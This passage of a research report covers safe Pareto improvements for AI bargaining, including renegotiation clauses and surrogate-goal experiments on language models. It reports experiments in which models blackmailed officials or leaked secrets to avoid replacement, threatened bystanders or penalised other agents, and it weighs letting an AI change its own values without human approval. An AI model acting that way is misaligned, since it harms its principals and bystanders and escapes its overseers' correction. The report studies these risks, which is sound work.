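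More flexible programs can fail too. In an example from DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting for their principals. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, Slot 2 is worth 1 and 3, and Slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, both principals get 0. If the first principal expects the other assistant to ask for Slot 2 but give way to a program that always insists on Slot 1, the best reply is to use such a program. If the only other possibility is that the second assistant always insists on Slot 2, insisting on Slot 1 is worthwhile whenever the chance that the second assistant is flexible is above 1 in 3. When both principals reason like this, each assistant insists on its own principal's favorite slot and the meeting never happens.

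The paper calls this a *subjective equilibrium*. Each program is the best choice given its player's beliefs, but the beliefs may be wrong.

### The renegotiation clause

A renegotiation program contains the player's original program and a proposal, which is a rule for replacing bad outcomes. The replacement must always be at least as good for both players as the original outcome. In plain language, the algorithm is:

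```
Read the other side's program.

If it has no renegotiation clause:
    act as the original program would.

If it has one:
    work out what the two original programs would do
    against each other.

    If both proposals replace that outcome with the same
    better one:
        carry out this side's part of the better outcome.
    Otherwise:
        carry out this side's part of the original outcome.
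```

In the meeting example, both proposals might replace any clash with Slot 3, so that each principal gets 1 instead of 0.

The original program can be anything, including the boldest commitment its owner would otherwise have made, so a party doesn't have to give up a bold commitment to use an SPI.

The clause has no effect unless both sides adopt it, whereas one party can adopt a surrogate goal alone. But an AI system can use the clause in a negotiation without changing its goals elsewhere.

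### Demands of 50% and 80%

DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives an example in which A and B are negotiating over the values of a successor AI. A demands a 50% share for its own values, while B demands 80% for its values and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. Both renegotiation programs propose that, if the demands clash, A and B each try to seize control without using doomsday devices, which would still be a fight but a much less destructive one.

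One can find a more exact fallback by asking what each side would get if it gave in completely. For simplicity, suppose conflict is worth nothing to either side.

| Outcome | A | B | Unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| B accepts A's demand | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| A accepts B's demand | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| Conflict | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Fallback | 20 | 50 | 30 |

The fallback is feasible because the two shares add up to only 70%. Both sides prefer it to conflict, and neither gets more than it would have got by conceding.

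Sharing the remaining 30% would reward stubbornness, though wasting it seems perverse. If A and B split it equally, A would get 35% and B 65%, so B would do better by refusing A's demand than by accepting it and getting 50%. B would do better still by demanding 90%. Full concession would then leave A with 10% and B with 50%, and splitting the unused 40% equally would raise their shares to 30% and 70%. Without the sharing, B's fallback depends only on A's demand, so demanding 90% would leave B's fallback at 50% and only reduce A's to 10%.

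The fallback removes the penalty for asking too much. If B would have accepted 50 for fear of conflict, it can now demand 80 and still get 50 if A refuses. A therefore wants to be sure that B isn't asking for more because A has the clause. DiGiovanni calls the required property *participation independence*, which means that a party makes the same demands it would have made if its counterpart had not taken part in the SPI. A further problem is that parties might raise their demands simply because they expect an SPI to be available.

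### The Pareto meet minimum

The proofs use a slightly different definition of the fallback, the *Pareto meet minimum*, which gives each player its lowest payoff across all Pareto-efficient outcomes. An outcome is *Pareto-efficient* if no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another.

If the possible settlements run from 50–50 to 20–80, A's lowest payoff is 20 and B's is 50. The Pareto meet minimum is then (20, 50), the same as the fallback above. But if A and B could agree on any split, each side's worst efficient outcome would be to get nothing, and the minimum would be (0, 0), which is no better than conflict in this example. The guarantee therefore depends on the range of possible settlements, not on the demands the parties make.

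The guarantee is worth much more when conflict is worse than total surrender. Macé and colleagues (2024), in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, describe two countries dividing a territory worth 100, where a war would leave each of them at −50. Any split is possible, so the guaranteed minimum is again (0, 0), but here that is 50 better for each country than war. Similarly, if two nuclear powers would both rather yield to any demand than be annihilated, the guarantee rules out annihilation.

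In the earlier extortion example, A demands 10, and carrying out the threat costs A 2 and B 50. If the only efficient outcomes are those in which B pays between 0 and 10, the Pareto meet minimum is 0 for A and −10 for B. After refusing, B could destroy 10 of its own resources, and A would not carry out the threat. If B still concedes half the time, A's expected gain rises from 4 to 5 and B's expected loss falls from 30 to 10. But B now loses 10 whether it concedes or not, so it may concede less often. If it conceded less than 40% of the time, A would do worse than before and would have no reason to take part. If B could pay as much as 50, its worst efficient outcome would be −50, and the guarantee would not protect it from this threat.

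### Why each side would add the clause

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé prove directly from the definitions that if both players add clauses with the same proposal, the result is an SPI. They also prove that, under an assumption about beliefs, a player never expects to lose by adding the clause to its program.

If the other program has no renegotiation clause, the new program acts as the old one would have. If the other program has a clause but makes a different proposal, both sides fall back on their original programs. If the proposals match, both sides do at least as well as before. This assumes that other programs will not punish the clause, so when no renegotiation happens, they respond to the new program exactly as they would have to the old one.

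The proof shows only that adding the clause is at least as good as leaving it out. To conclude that players will add it, we must also assume that they choose the program with more chances to coordinate when two programs are equally good. This assumption seems reasonable, but a party that thinks a match is unlikely has no strong incentive to add the clause.

### Offering a set of outcomes

The SPI selection problem arises again here. A match may well be unlikely, because the two sides can make different proposals. Suppose two countries would both rather hold a lottery for a territory than fight over it, but one will accept only a lottery weighted by each side's chance of winning the war, and the other only even odds. Their proposals don't match, so they go to war.

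The paper proposes that each program offer a set of acceptable outcomes instead of just one, an approach Macé and colleagues explain at more length. If the two sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. In the successor AI example, A might accept anything better than conflict that gives B at most 50, and B might accept anything better than conflict that gives A at most 20. The best outcome in both sets is (20, 50), and they reach it without either having to guess what the other would propose. A also keeps the chance of a better outcome. If B also turned out to accept an equal split, that split would be in both sets, and the rule would choose it.

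But simply adding the Pareto meet minimum to its set can leave a side worse off. Suppose the two sets would otherwise have led to 40 for each side. If A had also offered (20, 50), and B had accepted it too, the rule might select that instead, and A would get 20 less. The programs therefore adjust their offers after reading each other. If the two sides would otherwise end up at (40, 40), A's program adds only outcomes that give B exactly 50 and A at least 40. If they would otherwise fight, it adds outcomes that give B exactly 50 and A at least 20, while B's program adds outcomes that give A exactly 20 and B at least 50. The only outcome in both additions is then (20, 50).

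A stops at 50 because, if it also offered outcomes that gave B more, B could make sure of getting those outcomes by dropping A's favourites from its own set.

By the main theorem, adding these outcomes never makes a player worse off by its own estimate, under assumptions about beliefs like the one above. If all players add them, each gets at least its payoff in the Pareto meet minimum. The proof covers any number of players. The economist Matthew Rabin had earlier reached the same bound for players who know each other's strategies exactly, which this theorem does not require. Yudkowsky's method of working down a list of progressively worse deals also reaches the bound if everyone uses it, but he didn't prove that each player would want to use it.

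The players still have to agree on the rule that picks an outcome from the overlap. Macé and colleagues compare this to choosing a programming language, where everyone mainly wants to make the same choice. They argue that it isn't another bargaining problem, because a player who dislikes a rule can change its set to get the same result as under a different one. The theorem does require that if the overlap gains outcomes at least as good for everyone as the rule's current choice, the new choice leaves no one worse off.

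The selection problem is only partly solved, because the players may get little more than the minimum. In the example, they may still waste 30% of the resource. The paper proves that players can finish barely above the minimum even if they renegotiate many times and each round has to improve on the last. This happens when each player expects the other to make a large concession at the end, and so makes only tiny concessions itself.

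### What the results assume

The assumptions about beliefs carry much of the weight. For the main theorem, a player has to be certain that if it adds the extra outcomes to its set, the others will not respond by withdrawing any of theirs. Macé and colleagues originally described their assumptions about beliefs as mild. In the version of their post updated in July 2026, they call them "arguably strong".

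The players must also be able to read each other's programs perfectly, including what those programs would have done in other circumstances. To check for participation independence, A has to know what B would have demanded from a version of A without the clause, as well as B's actual demand of 80%. Current AI systems are far from this transparent. DiGiovanni suggests that a surrogate goal might be easier to verify. If a party hands all of its bargaining to an AI with such a goal, others may only need to check that the goal is real.

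The theorems also assume that the players choose their programs independently. No player sees another's program before submitting its own, or treats its own choice as evidence of what the others will choose. Two near-copies of the same AI might not meet the second condition. The theorems further assume that every player knows the others' payoffs. Macé and colleagues expect the results to extend to private information but have not shown this.

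### If one side commits first

The assumption of independent choice leaves out who commits first, which is largely what commitment races are about. Suppose B publishes its program, and A reads it before choosing its own. If B demands 80% and offers no fallback, A's best reply is to accept 20. If B adds the (20, 50) fallback, A can demand 50% and still get 20, so A loses nothing by holding out, and B may end up with 50 instead of 80. A party that moves first may therefore prefer not to offer the fallback. It could instead offer one that is slightly worse for A than conceding, say 19. That would give A a small reason to concede and still protect both sides if A had already bound itself.

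DiGiovanni reports from unpublished work that the core argument doesn't seem to require the parties to choose simultaneously, but he says this needs a more careful check. A party that commits first can try to influence the other by announcing its commitment. Including the clause could also reveal private information, such as how likely that party thinks a clash is. More speculatively, advanced AIs might respond to the beliefs or decision theory behind a commitment as well as the commitment itself.

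### If rivals judge by rough evidence

The argument that nobody would punish the clause assumes that rivals respond to the details of a program. A rival might instead look only at whether a program has a renegotiation clause, perhaps deliberately, to make itself harder to exploit. DiGiovanni, who credits this objection to James Faville and Lukas Finnveden, notes that an agent that refuses to use SPIs might then bargain harder with agents that do.

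Suppose a rival without the clause demands 50% from ordinary programs but 60% from any program that has it, on the theory that their owners are afraid of conflict. If A has the clause and demands 50%, the demands clash and A gets nothing instead of 50%. The clause doesn't help A here because the rival doesn't have it. Against a rival that has the clause and demands 80%, A gets 20% instead of nothing. If the clause matters only in these two cases, it benefits A on average only if A is more than two and a half times as likely to meet the second kind of rival as the first.

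### If the fallback makes aggression cheap

Finnveden also found a problem with the main construction. Under the paper's definition, a program that adds the extra outcomes offers a fallback to any counterpart that uses the same general kind of program, however harshly that counterpart renegotiates. The counterpart then has little to lose by becoming harsher.

For example, suppose B's program would have accepted a compromise of 35 for A and 60 for B, because holding out for 80 risked conflict. If conflict is worth 0 to B, B would hold out only if it thought the chance of A giving way was above 3 in 4. If A guarantees B a fallback of 50, holding out is worthwhile whenever that chance is above 1 in 3. B may therefore withdraw the compromise. A then gets 20 whether or not it gives way, instead of the 35 it would have got without offering the fallback.

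This example undermines the claim that B would gain nothing by withdrawing outcomes from its set, which was the reason for believing one of the theorem's assumptions. The theorem still follows from its assumptions. One of the paper's authors accepted the objection in a comment on the post and sketched a repair in which A would offer the fallback only if B did not respond to the offer by renegotiating more harshly. If B withdrew the compromise, it would also lose the fallback, so it would again need a chance above 3 in 4 to justify holding out.

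The commenter thought the repair seemed promising but was "not very confident" that it works. According to DiGiovanni's agenda, making the offer conditional looks straightforward but still needs formal confirmation. One difficulty is that A's offer would depend on how B's program responds to it, while B's response could depend on whether A makes the offer, so the two programs might wait for each other and never finish. The original paper avoids this by assuming that all programs eventually stop, and a proof of the repair would have to show that the conditional programs do too.

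## Surrogate goals in language-model agents

Today's AI systems are not transparent enough for renegotiation programs. Surrogate goals are easier to test, because a developer can instruct or train an existing system to react to a harmless threat as though it were serious. In April 2026, Oesterheld and colleagues reported on an attempt to do this with language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. As far as they know, it is the first experiment on surrogate goals.

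The surrogate goal in the experiment was to prevent threateners from burning their own money. An agent with this goal should take a threat to burn $100 as seriously as a threat to spend $100 on harming its user. The experiment tested whether the agent concedes to a surrogate threat exactly as often as it would have conceded to the matching default threat, which is one of the conditions for a surrogate goal to work.

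### The scenarios

The researchers built 101 scenarios, each with some background and several versions of a threat. In one, David owns a popular restaurant, and a fraudulent company called ScamCo offers to list the restaurant in its online directory for a large fee. He knows the company's reputation and declines. ScamCo then phones him and repeats the demand with a threat.

| Version | What ScamCo will do if David refuses |
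|---|---|
| Default threat | Spread damaging rumours about his restaurant, at a stated cost to itself |
| Surrogate threat | Burn the same amount of its own money |
| Pointless threat | Spend the same amount on something nobody cares about, such as baking pineapple pizzas |

A model reads one version and recommends either that David buy the listing or that he refuse. The pointless threat tests whether a model has started giving in to everything.

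GPT-4, an OpenAI model, wrote the scenarios from a dozen examples. People then reviewed all the scenarios twice and corrected most of them. The topics ranged from shoplifting and online fraud to trade wars and military coups.

In one example the researchers gave GPT-4, an airline demands that Miami's airport cut its landing fees by $30,000. If the airport refuses, the airline says it will cancel a route, which would cost the airline $100,000 and the airport $6.5 million. On these figures alone, the airport should concede if it thinks the chance that the airline will carry out the threat is more than about 1 in 217. If the airline instead threatened to burn $100,000, refusing would cost the airport nothing, but an agent with the surrogate goal would still have to concede as often as before.

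### What the models did without a surrogate goal

In early trials, some models seemed inclined never to give in to threats. This policy might be reasonable, but it makes a surrogate goal trivial to implement, because the model only has to refuse surrogate threats too.

Other models had the opposite problem, and even strong ones often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers suspect this comes from the training text, because a character in a story who makes an odd threat, such as baking nine loaves of very salty bread, usually has some reason to think the other person would mind. A model that concedes to every threat would pass a test of whether it concedes to threats to burn money, without having anything like a surrogate goal.

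The researchers therefore gave the models long instructions to act only for the user, weigh expected gains and losses, and ignore threats that were silly, trivial or not credible. They also told the models to give in when refusing would risk overwhelming harm, such as when a kidnapper demands ransom for a child. With these instructions, the models conceded often in some scenarios and rarely in others. These rates are a useful baseline for the experiment but a poor guide to how often the models would concede in ordinary use.

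The researchers gave each scenario to a model 20 times to estimate each rate. In one version, the model answered immediately. In another, it first wrote out its reasoning, known as a *chain of thought*.

### Four ways to add the goal

The simplest method was a single prompt that explained surrogate goals and instructed the model to treat burning $1,000 exactly like spending $1,000 on harming the user. The prompt gave short examples of what does and doesn't count as a surrogate threat, but no examples of complete answers. A model should concede to a surrogate threat with the same probability as it would have conceded to the matching default threat. A model that concedes to a default threat a quarter of the time might therefore need four sample answers to the surrogate threat, one conceding and three refusing, and every model would need its own set.

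Another method split the task into three steps:

1. **Detect.** The model checks whether the text contains a threat by someone to burn their own money.
2. **Translate.** If it does, the model rewrites the text so that the threatener spends the same amount on a more ordinary threat.
3. **Respond.** The model answers the rewritten text, or the original if it found no surrogate threat.

For example, a best-selling author threatens to burn $500,000 unless the publisher adds $300,000 to the promotion budget. In the translated version, the author threatens to leave for another publisher, which would also cost the author $500,000. The translation has to preserve everything else, including any hint that the author might be bluffing.

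Each step takes place in a separate conversation, so the model that makes the decision is given only an ordinary threat. If detection and translation work perfectly, it will respond as it would by default, because it is answering the same question. If one model did all three steps in the same conversation, it would have information showing that carrying out the threat wouldn't hurt the user, and it might refuse the demand for that reason. The discussion of surrogate goals could also influence its answer, for example by making it rely more on textbook game theory.

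The researchers also tried the three steps with a specially trained translator. They *fine-tuned* GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, by training it further on the paired threats from 71 scenarios, and tested it on the other 30.

Finally, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to respond to surrogate threats directly. They took its answers to default threats and trained it to give the same answers to the matching surrogate threats. A training example might therefore pair ScamCo's threat to burn money with several lines of reasoning about damaging rumours. The researchers thought this mismatch might confuse the model, but the method worked surprisingly well. They also trained the model to keep its usual answers to default threats and to refuse pointless threats. They used 69 scenarios for training and 32 for testing.

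In other versions, GPT-4 wrote the training answers. GPT-4 conceded at different rates from GPT-3.5, so the researchers discarded some of its answers to match GPT-3.5's rate for default threats. For example, if GPT-3.5 had conceded to a default threat 2 times out of 10 and GPT-4 conceded 5 times out of 10, the researchers would drop concessions until these made up a fifth of GPT-4's answers. GPT-3.5 still did better when trained on its own answers than on GPT-4's answers to default threats.

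### Measuring the match

For each scenario, the researchers compared the model's original rate of conceding to the default threat with its new rate of conceding to the surrogate threat. They squared the differences and averaged them over the scenarios. An average of 0.001 corresponds to a typical gap of about 3 percentage points.

Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of a rate, however. Two identical models that each concede half of the time will usually produce slightly different counts, so the raw score would make even a perfect method look flawed. The researchers corrected for this by subtracting the difference that chance alone should produce. If *x* and *y* are the two observed rates and *n* is the number of answers behind each, the corrected score is

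(*x* − *y*)² − *x*(1 − *x*)/(*n* − 1) − *y*(1 − *y*)/(*n* − 1)

Suppose a model concedes to the default threat 8 times out of 20 and to the surrogate threat 11 times out of 20. The squared difference is 0.0225, but chance alone would produce about 0.0257 on average, so the corrected score is −0.003. This estimate can be negative even though a true squared difference can't, and a negative score means the two rates were at least as close as one would expect from identical behaviour. A single scenario provides little evidence, so the researchers averaged over many.

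### How well the methods worked

Fine-tuning matched the default responses best, the three-step method came a close second, and the single prompt did much worse. The three-step method clearly beat simple prompting with or without the fine-tuned translator. The ranking was the same across the language models tested.

The close result between fine-tuning and the three-step method comes mostly from comparing different models, which makes their ranking less reliable. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, and with the three-step method that model refused to translate so many of the threats that it produced usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The failure of the single prompt is better supported, since it occurred in every model.

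A surrogate goal should also not change how the agent responds to default threats. Otherwise, the user could end up worse off against a threatener who had never heard of the goal. Fine-tuning and the three-step method both met this requirement, with estimated errors below zero. The single prompt again did badly, even though it included an instruction to respond to all other threats as before.

### Side effects

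The remaining tests checked for unwanted changes in the models' other behavior. With fine-tuning or the three-step method, models gave in to pointless threats no more often than before. With the single prompt, results varied by model.

An agent might also start trying to save banknotes when nobody is threatening anyone, for instance by campaigning against artists who burn money to protest capitalism. To check for this, the researchers used GPT-4 to write 1,216 scenarios in which real money might burn but nobody was making a threat. Someone planned to burn the money in 266 of them, and an accident put it at risk in the other 950. Because saving the money was sometimes sensible, the researchers looked at whether the surrogate goal changed the model's choice.

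| Method | Typical change in the chance of acting to save the money |
|---|---|
| Three steps | At most 1–5 percentage points, depending on the model |
| Single prompt, with a chain of thought | A little over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | About 9 points |
| Single prompt, without a chain of thought | More than 10 points |

The researchers think a change of over 10 points would be unacceptable for most uses. The three-step method has a built-in advantage here, because when the detection step finds no surrogate threat, the model receives the original question with no mention of surrogate goals. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so it can also affect how the model responds when there is no threat.

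Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no measurable effect on scores in standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. The single prompt made Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus much worse at some of these tests, apparently because the model refused more questions. The prompt did not lower the scores of GPT-4, which was about as capable. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, only the single prompt lowered scores, and only for a few models.

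The researchers also checked whether the models' stated attitudes had changed, using statements about topics such as seeking power or cooperating with other AIs. Most changes were small or absent, but this is weak reassurance because the models often declined to answer. Only 197 of roughly 2,200 statements got a valid answer from every combination of model and method, and none of those 197 concerned the desire for wealth.

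### From matching answers to deflecting threats

The experiment shows that an agent can respond to harmless threats much as it would to harmful ones. It leaves open whether this would lead threateners to make harmless threats, and small errors could be enough to stop them from doing so.

In the earlier example, A gains 4 on average from a default threat if the agent concedes half the time. Suppose the agent concedes to surrogate threats 47% of the time, a gap of 3 percentage points. A surrogate threat is then worth about 3.6 to A, so A prefers the default threat unless B reduces what A loses by carrying out the surrogate act. If the agent instead conceded 53% of the time, A would prefer surrogate threats but would also have more reason to threaten B. The squared error is the same in both cases, so an agent with a low score could have either problem.

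Average results also don't show how badly the agent does in the worst cases. ScamCo's lines were fixed in advance, whereas a real threatener could try different wordings until it found one that the agent handled badly. It might hint at burning money so vaguely that the detection step missed it, or add details that made the translated threat sound worse than anything the threatener could do. The scenarios include options for subtle or aggressive wording, and for threateners who argue that burning money matters, but the published results don't use them.

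Even a perfect match would leave a threatener indifferent between the two kinds of threat. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that one could also make the agent less likely to give in to default threats, which they expect to be easy to add to their methods. They studied exact matching first partly because it is harder. If a threatener overlooks the surrogate goal, however, this addition increases the expected loss from default threats. In the example, if the agent conceded to 45% of default threats instead of 50%, B's expected loss from each would rise from 30 to 32.

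The experiment did not test whether threateners would believe in the surrogate goal. Credibility may be a particular problem for the three-step method, because the method depends on software around the model. The agent's owner could show the code to a threatener and then switch off the detection and translation steps. Fine-tuning builds the behaviour into the model, but a threatener can't reliably detect it by inspecting the model.

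The models also had only two choices, whereas a real target could bargain, stall, call the police or try to limit the damage. If ScamCo spread rumours, David might pay for advertisements to repair his reputation, but it isn't clear what the equivalent response is when ScamCo burns money instead. The researchers raise a similar problem with third parties, because a default threat against one person may draw in someone else whom a surrogate threat would leave unaffected. They suggest directly measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat, which would avoid having to decide which responses are equivalent.

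Finally, the models were old by the time the results appeared, two years after the researchers fine-tuned them in April 2024. Newer models should make fewer mistakes when detecting and translating threats. But some of the clearest failures came from refusals, which depend on how developers train a model as well as on how capable it is.

### How newer models make and resist threats

Very little research measures how current models respond to threats in a negotiation. The most direct evidence is in *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which tested whether one AI agent could pressure another into giving its approval.

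Some models never made a conditional threat, while others made one in nearly every conversation. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, xAI's Grok 4.20 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 were among the most threatening, and they also threatened a named third party in most of their conversations. If that behaviour carried over to real negotiations, it would endanger the bystanders whom surrogate goals are partly meant to protect.

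The two Claude models almost never put a threat in a message, but in about a quarter of their conversations they used a tool that penalised the other agent, usually by recording its review as an obstacle to a product release. Counting threatening messages would miss these penalties. Across all the models, agents punished the target as a demonstration more often than they made a conditional threat.

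In the messages where targets gave approval, 71 sentences mentioned the threats or their consequences, but none presented them as a reason for approving. This is only weak evidence that the threats had no effect, because a model's explanation may leave out what changed its answer. *Inter-Agent Influence* also compares a baseline approval rate with the rates when attackers used a given tactic. But attackers choose when to threaten, and if they do it mostly when the target is already resisting, threats will look less effective than they are.

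Anthropic's *agentic misalignment* experiments tested whether models would act against the fictional companies that deployed them. The models pursued harmless business goals and could read sensitive information and send emails without approval. Some then learned that a newer version would replace them, or that the company's plans conflicted with their goal. Models from every developer tested resorted to harmful behaviour, such as blackmailing officials or leaking secrets, in at least some cases where nothing else would achieve their goals or prevent their replacement. They often did so despite direct instructions not to. The experiments show that models can come up with extortion unprompted. However, Anthropic designed the situations to leave them few alternatives, so the results don't indicate how often this would happen in ordinary work.

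Simulated wars resemble the largest threats more closely. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other in 21 nuclear crises. Some games could run for 40 turns, while others had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. Each model played 14 games, but Gemini had a deadline in 10 of them and Claude in only 6. Any difference between the models may therefore partly reflect their scenarios, and 21 games are too few to separate the effect of the model from that of the scenario. The setting also differs from extortion because a state in a nuclear crisis usually has its own reasons to fight.

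Most studies of AI bargaining concern ordinary deals. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), for example, measures how often agents in a supply chain reach agreement, how long they take and how much of the possible gain they capture. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) looks for threatening language, but only as a secondary label. Its example is an agent that says it will take all of a resource, leaving both sides with nothing, unless its partner gives way. This is a small-scale version of the threats this report covers. The same kind of label could record whether the agent carried out its threat after its partner refused.

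Studies of price negotiation offer some indirect evidence about how easy an agent would be to extort. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), human buyers and sellers usually settled at about $230,000, midway between their limits. Whether buying or selling, two small OpenAI models settled near $225,000, the lowest price the seller could accept. Several models also broke their instructions by revealing their limits early when selling. An agent that did the same under threat would reveal how much the threatener could demand.

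## How these defences can be foreclosed or misused

If today's language models can be given a rough surrogate goal, a far more capable AI could presumably adopt one, or some other SPI, without being asked. DiGiovanni, who wrote the Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda on SPIs in April 2026, thinks capable AIs probably will. He still wants to make it more likely, because the conflicts that SPIs could prevent are so large. If there were a 90% chance that AIs would use SPIs where they mattered, raising it to 95% would halve the risk that they don't.

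His main worry is *lock-out*, in which an earlier decision by an AI or a person removes the option of using an SPI, or the incentive to use it. Someone might make a crude commitment in a hurry, or do something that gives other parties a reason to refuse an SPI. He also points out that researchers don't yet fully understand when SPIs are attractive to each party, so people may be ruling them out without anyone noticing.

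AI systems might improve more slowly at this kind of reasoning than at other things. DiGiovanni reports that current models are mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even when given a lot of background material. This evidence is anecdotal, and models are improving quickly. But a single early mistake could foreclose these defences, since a system that reasons badly about bargaining may bind a successor that would have reasoned better.

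SPIs could also arrive too late, after a conflict has started. DiGiovanni emphasizes this less because asking developers to keep the option of SPIs open is less controversial than asking them to prioritize using them.

The agenda distinguishes two kinds of lock-out. In *implementation lock-out*, an AI would like to use an SPI but can't, for example because its developer has forbidden the necessary change. In *incentive lock-out*, every party could use an SPI that avoids catastrophe, but at least one no longer wants to. A developer can often prevent implementation lock-out by leaving a permission in place, but incentive lock-out is harder to repair because it depends on what other parties believe and have already done.

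Incentives to use SPIs can also shift without deliberate lock-in. An AI's willingness to use SPIs may depend on its views about decision theory, which DiGiovanni notes are not self-correcting. Later AIs might therefore inherit an aversion to SPIs from earlier AIs or from the people who trained them.

### A rule against changing values

In DiGiovanni's example of implementation lock-out, developers who haven't thought much about surrogate goals strictly prohibit their AI from changing its values without human approval. This is a sensible precaution, since an AI that can rewrite its own goals can remove whatever its developers put there. A war between AIs then kills all humans. The surviving AI may still care about the things people cared about, and other AIs can still threaten those things. A surrogate goal might protect them, but the AI can't adopt one because no human is left to approve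 the change.

He suggests an exception for cases where the change is a surrogate goal and the AI can't possibly check with humans. He thinks this would add minimal risk of misalignment, where an AI pursues goals its developers didn't intend.

The exception is narrow, and the original rule protects no one once everyone is dead, but the AI itself would have to judge whether both conditions hold. A misaligned AI could cut its own communications and declare humans unreachable, or present a goal it already wanted as a surrogate. An honest AI could also be wrong, perhaps because a rival had jammed its communications. Training an AI to follow a rule with an exception might also make it treat the rule as more flexible than its developers intended.

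Whether the exception is worthwhile depends on numbers that nobody has. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that an AI will survive without humans and need a surrogate goal, and that the goal would then save 10% of the future's potential value. The exception would then be worth 0.01% of that value. Suppose also that misalignment would destroy all of that value. The exception would then do more harm than good if it raised the chance of misalignment by more than 0.01 percentage points. The break-even point would be higher if the threats could make the future worse than nothing.

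Other arrangements would leave less to the AI's judgement. Humans could approve a specific surrogate goal in advance, so that the AI would only have to judge whether it had lost contact, or they could give it the goal from the start, leaving it nothing to judge. Depending on its wording, a rule about values might also not stop the AI from simply responding to surrogate threats as it would to real ones.

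He wants to collect more scenarios like this one and turn them into a checklist of warning signs for AIs and the people working with them. The checklist would help less if most lock-out comes from commitment races, which he thinks are hard to influence reliably. He is also preparing a case for technical staff at AI companies that would include historical precedents such as single combat and "counting coup", a custom among Native American peoples of the Great Plains in which warriors won honour by touching an enemy without killing him.

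### When conflict looks harmless

SPIs can create a problem similar to *moral hazard*, the tendency to take more risks when someone else, such as an insurer, will bear the losses. If a surrogate goal or renegotiation clause leads a party to expect little harm from conflict, that party may choose higher demands from the start, even though the measure itself doesn't raise anyone's demands.

In the earlier game, two AIs each claim 40% or 60% of a resource and destroy it if both claim 60%. An SPI could replace the fight with a milder contest that leaves each AI with 30%. If the AIs keep making the same claims, both gain. But if they take the milder contest into account, claiming 60% is worthwhile whenever the other has less than a 1 in 2 chance of doing the same, compared with 1 in 5 without the SPI. The symmetric equilibria are as follows.

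| | How often each AI claims 60% | How often they clash | Average payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| No SPI | 20% | 4% | 48 |
| SPI, claims unchanged | 20% | 4% | 49.2 |
| SPI, claims adjusted | 50% | 25% | 45 |

With adjusted claims, both AIs do worse than they would have without the SPI, even though each fight is less destructive. People living nearby might still prefer the SPI if the original fights would have killed them and the milder ones would not. But an AI that foresees the adjustment has a reason to refuse to take part.

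This is closely related to Kovarik's main objection. He argues that an SPI works fully as intended only if everyone behaves as though SPIs didn't exist outside the negotiation. He gives the example of a merchant whose caravan passes through a forest full of bandits. The bandits can ambush the caravan with weapons, or both sides can agree to an SPI in which the bandits make their demand unarmed and the caravan treats them as if they were armed. The table gives the merchant's payoff first and the bandits' second.

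| Merchant's orders to the caravan | Armed ambush | Unarmed demand under the SPI |
|---|---|---|
| Give in | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Resist | −2, −2 | 9, −1 |

If the caravan has orders to give in either way, the SPI raises both payoffs from 3 to 4. But a merchant who knows that the bandits will be unarmed does better by ordering the caravan to resist, which gives the bandits −1 instead of 3. If the bandits can show the merchant beforehand that they will stay armed, they should refuse the SPI, because the merchant will then order the caravan to give in.

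Because making banditry unprofitable may seem like a good thing, Kovarik considers a version with rangers, who keep the forest clear of monsters and can earn 1 by quitting to do something else. With the SPI available, they quit. The merchant can't trade safely without them, and so stays at home and earns 0. Both sides would have been better off with the original payoffs of 3.

Changes like the merchant's may be almost impossible to detect. The merchant could hire tougher guards years before any ambush, without realising that the SPI influenced the choice. Even if nobody intends to bargain harder, tougher negotiators may do better once conflict is safer, and others may then copy them.

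Oesterheld replied that he knew the approach needed this condition, but thought it was often realistic. If an agent changes its own goals immediately, the new goals guide everything it does afterwards. Or two people could send lawyers to negotiate and pay them only according to how well they do under the SPI's payoffs. The lawyers would know the stakes were artificial but would still have a reason to take them seriously. Oesterheld admitted that a client might pick a more aggressive lawyer for the occasion, and Kovarik suspects people are better at this than they realise. The reply is more convincing for a single, isolated negotiation than for AI development, where developers make years of training decisions before their systems bargain over anything important.

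### Two tests for unchanged demands

DiGiovanni proposes two ways to check that an SPI hasn't led a party to demand more. The first, *participation independence*, is the condition already mentioned for renegotiation programs, under which a party's demands don't depend on whether its counterpart takes part. The second, *foreknowledge independence*, requires that a party's demands be the same as if it had known, before setting them, that its counterpart wouldn't take part.

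He gives the example of an agent that passes the first test but fails the second. It demands 60% whether or not its counterpart takes part, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known the counterpart would refuse.

Suppose A must choose its demand before finding out whether B will use an SPI. B will certainly accept a demand for 50% but has a 70% chance of accepting one for 60%. If B refuses, conflict leaves both with nothing, while the SPI would leave A with 40 and B with 30.

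| A's demand | A's average payoff if B doesn't take part | A's average payoff if B takes part | A's average payoff if there is a 90% chance that B takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 60% | 42 | 54 | 52.8 |

If A thinks there is a 90% chance that B will take part in the SPI, it demands 60%. A passes the participation test because it doesn't change its demand when it finds out what B has done. But A fails the foreknowledge test because demanding 60% is worthwhile only because it expects B to take part. If B doesn't take part, there is a 30% chance of conflict. Had A known that B wouldn't take part, it would have demanded 50% and there would have been no conflict.

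Participation independence means that A's demand doesn't depend on whether B takes part, so B can't weaken its bargaining position by joining. In the model behind renegotiation programs, this condition is met automatically because the parties choose their programs independently. A party can therefore meet the condition and still demand more because it expects others to use the SPI.

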